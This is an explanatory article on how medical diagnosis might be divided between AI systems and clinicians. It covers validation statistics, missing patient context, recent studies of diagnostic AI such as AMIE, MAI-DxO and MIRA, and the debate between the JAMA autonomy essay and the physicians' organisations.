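# Dividing medical diagnosis between AI systems and clinicians

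## How AI systems take part in diagnosis

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do parts of medical diagnosis. Some mark suspicious areas on scans, some estimate the probability of a disease, and the newest ones ask patients questions by text and list the conditions that might explain the answers. Hospitals and regulators therefore have to decide which diagnostic questions an AI system should lead on and which must stay with a clinician. High accuracy alone is not enough to decide this, because a system can be right about most patients and still be wrong about one whose diagnosis depends on a fact it never receives.

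### The steps of a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. A clinician gathers information, interprets it and names the likely disease, usually as a list of candidates called a differential diagnosis. If the list is still too long, or the leading candidate explains the symptoms badly, the clinician chooses another question, examination or test and repeats the cycle. Some doubt usually remains, and the cycle ends when it is small enough to choose a treatment. How small depends on the disease. With a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, delay is so dangerous that clinicians test and treat on fairly slight suspicion.

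A test result means little until someone interprets it alongside the patient's history, the physical examination and how likely the disease was before the test. The committee gives the example of a positive HIV screening result in a person at low risk, which clinicians have misread as proof of infection when it was a false positive.

Image classifiers interpret a scan or photograph for one kind of finding and return a label, a score or an outlined region. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* that such systems work from the brightness and arrangement of pixels, without clinical context. In hospitals they commonly screen incoming scans for bleeding in the skull, clots in the lungs or a collapsed lung, and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. A clinician has already seen the patient and chosen the scan before the software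 runs.

A risk score takes a fixed set of values that someone else has to collect, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and returns a probability. It is used in the naming step and, where a threshold is attached, in choosing what to do next. For example, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that guidance in England and Wales at the time recommended offering statins once ten-year cardiovascular risk reached 10%.

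Conversational systems take part in all four steps. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's system AMIE chat with 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice in the days before an urgent appointment. AMIE chose its questions based on its current candidate diagnoses and the information still missing from the patient's account, then gave the patient a list of possible conditions to discuss with the clinician. The list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and ranked it first for 55.

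Other systems also order tests, so far in simulation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which works through 304 difficult published cases, deciding what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and provides facts on request. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (October 2026) reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That comparison has now passed peer review, but it took place in a controlled simulation (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the German system MIRA takes histories, orders laboratory work and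 imaging, and writes treatment plans inside a simulated hospital record.

### Validation on past cases

Before anyone relies on such a system, its developers or independent researchers measure how often it is right. They run it on a test set of cases that were not used to build it and compare each output with a reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or expert panel whose result counts as correct. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines the two usual measures. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the proportion of people without the disease whom it clears.

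A hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues shows the arithmetic. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, and one in ten patients who come to a family doctor with a cough or sore throat has such an infection. For 1,000 patients that gives:

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Test negative | 28 | 828 | 856 |
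| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test detects 72 of the 100 infections and correctly gives a negative result for 828 of the 900 uninfected patients. Only half of its positive results are correct (72 of 144), because uninfected patients far outnumber infected ones. The same calculation applies to an image classifier.

In the same example, a second study of the same test reports 97% for both measures. Its researchers took 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 uninfected people from the orthopaedic clinic. Few of them were borderline cases, which are the ones tests get wrong. A family doctor who trusted the 97% figures would take a positive result to mean a 78% chance of infection, when in the doctor's own practice the chance is 50%. Methodologists call this dependence on the mix of patients the spectrum effect. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian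 indicators of performance* makes the stricter claim that a test's sensitivity has no definite value until someone specifies the population.

Every accuracy figure therefore comes with a validated range, meaning the patients, inputs and questions on which someone has measured the system's accuracy. Within that range the figure is an average. If *w* is the share of the diseased patients who belong to a given subgroup, then

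overall sensitivity = *w*₁ × sensitivity₁ + *w*₂ × sensitivity₂ + …

A sensitivity of 90% may be an average of 95% in four-fifths of the patients and 70% in the remaining, harder fifth. If the same software is used at a hospital where the harder group makes up half of the patients, overall sensitivity drops to 82.5%.

An AI system's accuracy can vary widely between conditions. MIRA named the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of more than 500 emergency cases, but The Decoder reports 98.6% for appendicitis and 72.4% for pneumonia. The physicians in the comparison also did worse on pneumonia. Variation in diagnostic accuracy is much older than AI. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed cervical smear tests in 1,781 women and found that sensitivity or specificity shifted with age, study setting and human papillomavirus test result,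 which a single overall figure would have hidden.

The reference standard also has weaknesses. In the AMIE study, three physicians read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, often because the complaint had cleared up by itself, and AMIE's measured accuracy tended to be higher in that group. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that a presumptive diagnosis is a weaker standard. For those patients, "accurate" nearly means "in agreement with the clinician", so accuracy is a poor basis for claiming that either AMIE or the clinician is better at diagnosis.

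Reporting guidelines now cover much of this information. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to the older checklist, including items on the datasets, how researchers evaluated the AI system, and fairness between groups of patients. A well-reported study lets a hospital see where the system's validated range ends, but better reporting does not extend that range.

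### Unfamiliar cases and missing facts

A system with good validation results can fail a patient in two different ways that discussions of AI in medicine often treat as one.

A case may lie outside the range for which the software was validated. For example, software tested on adults' chest X-rays may be given a child's, or the hospital may buy a scanner whose images look different. The accuracy figure then does not apply, and nobody knows what the right figure would be. Such cases can also be hard to screen out. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint, the latter because no earlier study had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. Two patients passed the screening anyway because the complaint on their chart was not what they wanted to talk about, and the reasons for excluding them emerged only during the chat.

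The other is that the case looks entirely ordinary but a decisive fact is missing. Let X be the recorded inputs, meaning everything the system receives about the patient, such as an image, laboratory values and typed answers. Let U be the missing context, meaning the facts that bear on the diagnosis but are absent from X.

In an invented example, two men of sixty have identical chest X-rays showing a hazy shadow in the upper right lung. One has had a fever, shaking chills and a cough for three days, which points to pneumonia. The other has no fever, has smoked for forty years, has lost nine kilograms since the spring and has begun to cough up blood, which points to lung cancer. An image classifier that receives only the X-ray gives the same output for both men, although the history ought to change the answer for at least one of them.

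Suppose that of 300 patients with this picture, 200 have a history like the first man's and 100 a history like the second's. Pneumonia is the cause in 95% of the first group and in 20% of the second, which makes 190 + 20 = 210 patients, or 70% of the whole. In symbols, with the sum running over the possible histories *u*:

P(pneumonia | X) = Σ P(pneumonia | X, U = *u*) × P(U = *u* | X) = 0.95 × ⅔ + 0.20 × ⅓ = 0.70

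A classifier that reports "pneumonia, 70%" is giving the best estimate anyone could make from the image alone. But if the hospital always acts on the likelier diagnosis, it will be wrong about 80 of the 100 patients with the second man's history, and nothing in the image will distinguish them from the other patients. Laboratory values have the same limitation. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker that helps to diagnose heart failure but may also rise in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs.

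The two problems need different remedies. If the system fails on children's X-rays, researchers can collect children's X-rays, retrain the system and test it again. More images of the shadow would not help the system tell the two men apart, but asking about their histories would, because it moves that information from U into X. Similarly, an alarm for unusual images may catch the child's X-ray but will miss the man with cancer, because his image does not look unusual.

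Which information is missing depends on the system. The patient's history is in U for an image classifier but in X for AMIE, to the extent that the patient types it. The sound of the patient's breathing is in U for both. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases, using the text of the records available to the physicians at the time. The researchers stressed that clinicians at the bedside must also consider images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Simulations account for information outside the record even less well. The program that played the patient for MIRA could reveal only what the medical record contained, so unrecorded facts could not count against the system or in favour of the physicians competing with it.

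### Assistive and autonomous use

The consequences of either failure depend on whether a clinician reviews the AI system's output before it affects the patient. With assistive AI, a clinician does this review, while the output of autonomous AI takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a range of arrangements between the two. In all the imaging deployments that Obuchowicz and colleagues surveyed, a physician still issued the final report.

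The label "assistive" fits a single step better than a whole product. Software that reorders a radiologist's queue is assistive in the diagnosis, since the radiologist still reads every scan, but the reordering takes effect before any clinician has looked. The radiology review cites a hospital deployment in which reordering cut the average time to a report on scans showing a pulmonary embolism from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. It also cites a simulation in which the longest waits could grow unless the designers added safeguards. A patient whose scan the software wrongly ranks low may wait longer.

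A clinician's planned review of an AI system's work may not happen. A physician watched every AMIE chat live, and the clinician due to see the patient received the transcript beforehand. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, these clinicians reported having had no chance to read it before the visit.

### Three views and the facts that divide them

One view is that AI should lead wherever it is more accurate, because a less accurate human who can overrule it will, on balance, make results worse. A second is that a clinician should decide every case, with AI as an adviser, because only the clinician can examine the patient and answer for the outcome. A third is that hospitals should give AI the tasks and cases for which it has proved reliable and leave the rest to clinicians.

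People who hold these views disagree partly about values, such as who should bear responsibility for a mistake, but much of their disagreement is about facts. They disagree about whether clinicians have decisive information that the data lack, or whether U is mostly empty or just as unknown to clinicians. They also disagree about whether an AI system can tell when a case exceeds its limits, including a case like the second man's, where the image shows no sign of trouble. A third question is whether clinicians catch the errors of the AI systems they supervise. If they mostly do not, requiring a clinician to decide every case protects patients far less than it appears to.

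## The view that AI should lead wherever it is more accurate

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla defend this view in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. The essay contradicts the position of the main American physicians' organisations. The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist, and the American College of Physicians wants AI to stay in a supportive role. Emanuel is a bioethicist, and two of his co-authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

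### The argument step by step

The essay covers the cognitive part of medicine, which excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical work. Its authors claim that large language models already match or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

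Medical Economics lists some of the studies behind this claim. In 159 simulated consultations, physician reviewers rated Google's AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they worked on from that set. In a 2023 randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care, a good result on a narrow task with a measurable target.

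The essay then predicts that the gap will grow, because the models are improving quickly while physicians who rely on them may lose skills. Its most disputed claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two working together. This claim rests mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments with human-AI teams.

The reasoning is easier to see in a formula. If a physician reviews every answer the AI system gives, then

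team accuracy = AI accuracy + share of answers the physician corrects − share of answers the physician spoils

Suppose the AI system is right about 90 patients in 100. A physician who corrects four of the ten errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct answers (4.5 patients) lowers the team's accuracy to 89.5%. As the system becomes more accurate, it becomes harder for a reviewer to improve on it, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. The authors conclude that for these tasks a physician "in the loop" is more likely to add errors than to remove them, and they expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

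Medical Economics uses chess as a precedent. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and programs. But both players in a chess game see the whole board, whereas a physician who has examined the patient may know something the AI system does not. The physician can then be right to overrule the system, even if it diagnoses more accurately from the facts it has.

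The authors acknowledge several limits. Most of the evidence comes from simulated consultations, and rules on liability, licensing and payment make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. Language models can behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail. A few studies since 2024 found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and in cases with atypical features.

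The atypical cases are a bigger problem for the argument than the other caveats, because the argument depends on AI being consistently better, and an overall lead does not guarantee that. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are typical and 20 are atypical. The AI system correctly diagnoses 95% of the typical patients and 60% of the atypical ones, while physicians correctly diagnose 85% and 75%. The system is more accurate overall, at 88% to 83%, yet physicians are better with the atypical patients. If someone could tell the two groups apart beforehand and send each to the better diagnostician, accuracy would rise to 91%. Much therefore depends on whether "wherever" refers to whole tasks or to groups of patients within them, and the essay mostly applies it to whole tasks.

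### How much the systems had to find out

The main 2026 comparisons differ in how much information the AI system received at the start and how much it had to ask for. A system that starts with a good record benefits from the work of whoever took the history.

OpenAI's o1 outperformed two physicians at diagnosing patients from emergency records, but it did not have to request any information. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The Slop, a little-known news site whose numbers deserve some caution, reports that at triage the model was right or nearly right about 67% of the 76 patients, compared with 50% to 55% for the two physicians, a difference of 9 to 13 patients.

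One of those patients had a blood clot and was not getting better, and the medical team suspected that the anticoagulants had stopped working. The model identified a history of lupus in the record as a possible explanation for the inflamed lungs, and this was correct. The deciding fact was in the recorded inputs (X), but the physicians had missed it. A system that reads the whole record every time has an advantage in such cases. The study cannot show how the model would have done if nobody had written the lupus down.

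MIRA had to gather information by questioning the simulated patient and choosing which examinations, blood tests and scans to request. It received the results as text, so it did not have to interpret images. In a direct comparison, MIRA and physicians worked through 311 cases under the same conditions. The Decoder reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and residents.

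A lead of almost ten points is substantial, but four specialists are a small sample, and they worked in the German emergency system while the records came from a hospital in Boston. The records are also available to researchers, so the language models behind MIRA may have been trained on some of them. All the cases fell into eight disease categories. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol, a cardiologist, adds that the data were clean and complete, whereas information from real patients is incomplete and conflicting. MIRA's developers do not draw the *JAMA* essay's conclusion from their results. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents the system as a co-pilot, and Jakob Kather, whose group helped to build it, says that physicians will keep ultimate responsibility.

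According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with much less information, just two or three sentences about the patient. The language model that holds the case file doesn't answer vague requests or give hints. Inside MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles, including one that keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one that looks for evidence against the top-ranked one, and one that objects to expensive tests that would add little.

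In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first. The patient admitted drinking it, and a laboratory test confirmed it, for a total of $795. The question moved the deciding fact from the missing context (U) into X. It was bound to work in the simulation because the program answering from the case file does not give false answers, but a real patient might have denied drinking hand sanitiser.

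The peer-reviewed results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians in the table could consult reference materials. Without them, physicians solved only about 22% of the difficult cases. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the language model it runs on. According to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the difficult cases, and the added panel of roles made almost no difference on the emergency cases. Similarly, The Decoder reports that AMIE's specialised design helped a great deal with an older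 Gemini model and hardly at all with a newer one. Both findings support the essay's premise that general progress in AI carries over to medicine.

The size of MAI-DxO's lead is harder to interpret. The journal chose its cases because they were difficult and instructive, and a generalist who met one in practice would usually call a specialist. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure false alarms. When MAI-DxO or a physician ordered a test that was missing from the file, the program generated a result that fitted the rest of the case. Such results would rarely be misleading, as real ones sometimes are, so ordering extra tests is safer in the simulation than in a hospital.

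The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they were also selected. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every patient had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that patients who went straight to intensive care were left out. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on them. Such errors would not obviously favour AI or clinicians, but they make it difficult to treat a score of 80.3% as an absolute measure of accuracy.

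A 2026 study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians, using human actors as patients. AMIE and the physicians each handled 100 cases by text chat, with three visits per case about two days apart, so both had to get the history by questioning the actor. AMIE could consult more than 600 clinical guidelines, and one part of it worked through them while another carried on the conversation. Reviewers judged its overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, against 72% for the physicians. By the third visit the figures were 98% and 81%, Topol reports.

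These ratings are about what to do next, so they bear more on the essay's claims about tests and treatment than on diagnosis. Part of the gap also comes from how much each side wrote down. In Topol's example, a physician wrote "give an antibiotic", while AMIE named the drug, the dose and the number of days and added a reminder to check for a penicillin allergy. The fuller plan is more useful to whoever has to carry it out, but the physician may well have known the rest. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted by The Decoder, similarly says many of the advantages were in precision and completeness, with less difference in clinical correctness. AMIE's developers say it is not ready for use in real care.

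### Clear test results and harder diagnoses

Some reports say that MIRA's lead over physicians was larger in diseases with a clear-cut test than in pneumonia or urinary tract infection. The published figures partly support this. Topol gives 95.2% for MIRA and 78.6% for the specialists in pancreatitis, and 100% against 88% in appendicitis. Both leads, 17 and 12 points, exceed the overall lead of just under 10, so the average lead in the other diseases must have been smaller. But the lead was not necessarily small in pneumonia, which The Decoder counts among the conditions in which MIRA beat the doctors.

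*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that pneumonia and urinary infection are harder for these systems in absolute terms. The researchers tested a successor called MIRA-v2 with three newer language models, as well as their own system, Decision2Care, which chooses from lists of options and attaches a probability to each. They had removed cases in which the patient's history already revealed the diagnosis.

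| Disease | Cases in the newer test | MIRA-v2, lowest to highest of three models | Decision2Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 98.5–99.2% | 99.9% |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 94.2–98.5% | 91.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 18 | 60.0–82.2% | 82.2% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 37.1–53.3% | 45.7% |

The original MIRA scored 72.4% on pneumonia. The newer figures are lower, but the drop may mean little because the cases and the language models both changed, and 21 patients is a very small sample. The pattern across diseases is more convincing because it appears in systems with quite different designs.

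Bao and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to explain it. When they removed the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed, Decision2Care's accuracy in pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. Pneumonia and urinary infection have no equivalent test. A shadow on a chest X-ray can have several causes, and bacteria in the urine do not always mean an infection that needs treatment. Diagnosing either disease depends more on how the patient looks and feels, and the "correct" answer in the record is itself partly a judgement.

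The number of tests therefore matters when comparing MIRA with the specialists. Topol reports that MIRA ordered more blood tests, 51% against 28%, without saying what these are percentages of, and that it ordered substantially fewer scans. If a missing enzyme result can ruin the diagnosis of pancreatitis, some of MIRA's 17-point lead may come from ordering the right blood test more often. Choosing the right test is a diagnostic skill, so MIRA deserves credit for it. But the specialists may also have been limiting tests out of habit, which makes sense in a real emergency department but has no benefit in a simulation.

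Extra tests have drawbacks that accuracy figures can miss. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A healthy person who has 20 independent tests then has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95²⁰), and each abnormal result may lead to more tests. A study in which every patient has one of eight serious diseases will show little of this problem.

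None of this refutes the view, which requires only that AI be more accurate than physicians. An AI system that is correct in half of its pneumonia cases would still qualify if physicians did worse. But AI's advantage is best documented in diseases where a test result is nearly enough for a diagnosis, and the evidence is weaker where the physician's own examination should matter most.

### Whether a better process gives better outcomes

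Sumant Ranji, a physician, raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the studies that favour AI measure processes, such as ordering the recommended test, rather than outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Researchers who study the quality of health care have often found that improving a process did little for patients, and Ranji thinks the field could again mistake better processes for better outcomes. His main example is a randomised trial in Kenya.

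Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the electronic record with an AI adviser and 51 to use the same record without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer might remember the AI's advice from one patient when treating the next. The adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read what the officer typed and made suggestions about diagnosis and treatment without being asked. The officer could ignore them.

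The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the adviser as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). Treatment plans improved by a similar amount. An expert panel assessed the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

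The raw rates slightly favour the control group, but the comparison reverses after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Ranji writes that "the process improved, but the outcome did not", which is a little stronger than the data allow, because a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is still possible.

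The benefit in this setting may be modest at best, because most patients in primary care get better whatever the diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment fails in 3% of patients with a wrong diagnosis and 1.7% of those with a right one, and that the AI adviser cuts wrong diagnoses from 30% to 20% of patients. Treatment failure would then fall from 2.09% to 1.96%. A trial would need about 180,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Similarly, Agweyu and colleagues report that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

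The notes may also have improved more than the care did. An officer who adopts the adviser's wording writes a better note even if the patient would have received the same treatment without it. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who used the adviser, but those are also process measures.

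### What the view's holders can reply

Supporters of this view can reply that the Kenyan trial tested AI advice to clinicians rather than AI alone, and the *JAMA* essay predicts that this arrangement will waste part of what the AI system can offer. Some of the trial's own data fit that prediction. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the AI system's most serious alerts, issued when it judged the officer's entries to be wrong or harmful. They rated 92% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. In 71.6%, the reviewers considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

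Those numbers fit poorly with the assumption that a human reviewer mainly filters out bad advice, but they do not show that patients would have done better with AI alone. The adviser received only what the officer had asked, observed and typed, so an autonomous version would have needed another way to collect that information. Questions by text chat could replace part of it, as they do with AMIE, but not the physical examination. A 4% rate of unsafe or inappropriate advice is low for an adviser but worrying for a system that acts on its own, because some of that advice would have reached patients with no one to stop it.

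Supporters of this view can also point out that GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues say that newer versions will probably do better. But the same objection applies to favourable results from models just as old. MIRA ran partly on GPT-4o, and AMIE's published comparison used a Gemini model that Google has since replaced.

Perhaps supporters' best reply is that it seems unfair to hold AI to a higher standard of proof than physicians. Health systems license physicians on the basis of examinations and supervised practice, without requiring each one to show in a randomised trial that patients live longer under their care. The comparison is limited, however, because physicians train for years on real patients before they work unsupervised. A fault in one widely used AI system can also reach patients in thousands of clinics at once, whereas a physician's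 mistakes affect only that physician's patients. How much evidence from real patients an AI system should have before it leads remains an open question, and at present there is very little.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians, according to Libnanews. The study would use real patients instead of a simulated one, but it still would not measure whether they recover. Topol wants randomised trials comparing AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together, which would test the essay's central claim directly. He does not expect such a trial soon, because the models keep changing and it would be hard to fund and carry out.

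## The view that a clinician should decide every case

The main American physicians' organisations hold some version of this view. The American Medical Association (AMA) made it a lobbying position in June 2026, two months before the *JAMA* essay appeared. AMA members have a financial interest in the outcome, as do two of the essay's authors, so the AMA's reasons need as much checking as the essay's.

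### What the physicians' organisations ask for

Delegates at the AMA's annual meeting told the association to press for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including diagnostic systems. As Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026), such systems would have to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", and would need auditable data on safety and efficacy. The delegates also asked the AMA to study the licensing of AI systems.

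Under that wording, a physician can direct a system without reviewing each of its answers, just as physicians let nurses give vaccines under a standing order without seeing every patient. The association's public statements are stricter. The AMA press release on the new policies calls AI an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". John Whyte, the association's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop". But he added that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which would allow software to do a good deal without a physician.

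The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, set out its position in a policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024). The ACP wrote that AI should "complement and not supplant" the decisions of clinicians. It accepted that AI tools may sometimes outperform clinicians, but still wanted the physician's training and observations to remain central, because incomplete or faulty inputs can mislead a system and then the physician who relies on it.

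According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the ACP's September 2026 ethics paper now accepts autonomous AI in rare cases, for decisions of low risk and low complexity, as long as a clinician can always step in. The strict form of the view, that a clinician should decide every case, therefore goes further than the ACP does.

### Wachter's case for AI-aided physicians

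Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, published *A Giant Leap*, a book about AI in health care, in early 2026. Emanuel and his co-authors treat him as an opponent in their *JAMA* essay. In its opening, which Khosla Ventures reproduces, they write that Wachter expects physicians aided by AI to provide the best care and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class".

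Wachter does not think a doctor needs to be involved in every case. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he predicts that AI will handle the daily management of cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure, perhaps with a doctor available for complex problems. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he warns against being "too wedded to the idea that there has to be a doctor for everything". He asks why a patient should need a doctor to get a prescription if an AI system can diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection. He would keep physicians for complex illness and emotionally difficult problems.

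One of those examples, urinary tract infection, is doubtful because it was among the diseases that MIRA-v2 diagnosed least reliably. But the few patients in that test came from hospital records and were probably harder to diagnose than an otherwise healthy woman with typical symptoms. A list of simple diseases is of limited use unless it also specifies which patients it covers.

Wachter's main reason is the shortage of physicians. He cites a study that found a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to provide the recommended preventive care. If every decision requires a physician, some patients will wait a month for one or end up in an emergency department, so for these patients AI should be compared with delayed care.

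In Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, Leanna Knight, a delegate at the AMA meeting, raises the opposite worry, that poorer communities may get "algorithmic care" in place of a physician's evaluation. Both views could be right, since the same service could be better than what those patients have now but worse than what richer patients get.

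Wachter also says he does not know what should happen if studies show that a human in the loop makes the results worse, a question on which the *JAMA* essay depends. His case for physicians is therefore partly a prediction, which better evidence could overturn.

### Three reasons for keeping a clinician

In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA says physicians should continue to integrate the evidence, balance competing risks, make decisions that fit the patient's circumstances and preferences, and be accountable. This position rests on three separate claims: clinicians know more about the patient, diagnosis involves value judgements, and someone must answer for the result.

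The claim about knowledge is factual, and it is stronger for some systems than for others, because a conversational system can ask for much of the information an image classifier lacks. It is also easy to confuse with a simpler point about checking for errors. At the AMA meeting, Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, retold another delegate's story about an AI program that misread a patient's laboratory results. The program mistook a haemoglobin level of 11.2, which is at most somewhat low, for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes.

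A clinician might well have noticed the mistake, but the correct information was in the recorded inputs (X), so catching the mistake required no missing context (U). A second program that compared the diagnosis with the original laboratory report might also have caught it. This second-hand story supports checking what AI systems produce, but it is not evidence that clinicians know facts missing from the data.

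### The value judgement in a diagnosis

What to do about a possible disease depends on both its probability and the consequences of each kind of mistake, so even a perfect estimate of the probability is not enough to decide. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start it.

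The standard way to make this exact is the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out in terms of expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse off a patient with the disease is without treatment than with it. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Treatment is right when

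*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

or, after rearranging,

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds of disease. The threshold probability, at which treating and not treating are equally good, is *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is 10 times worse, it is 1/11, or about 9%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which means that a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm.

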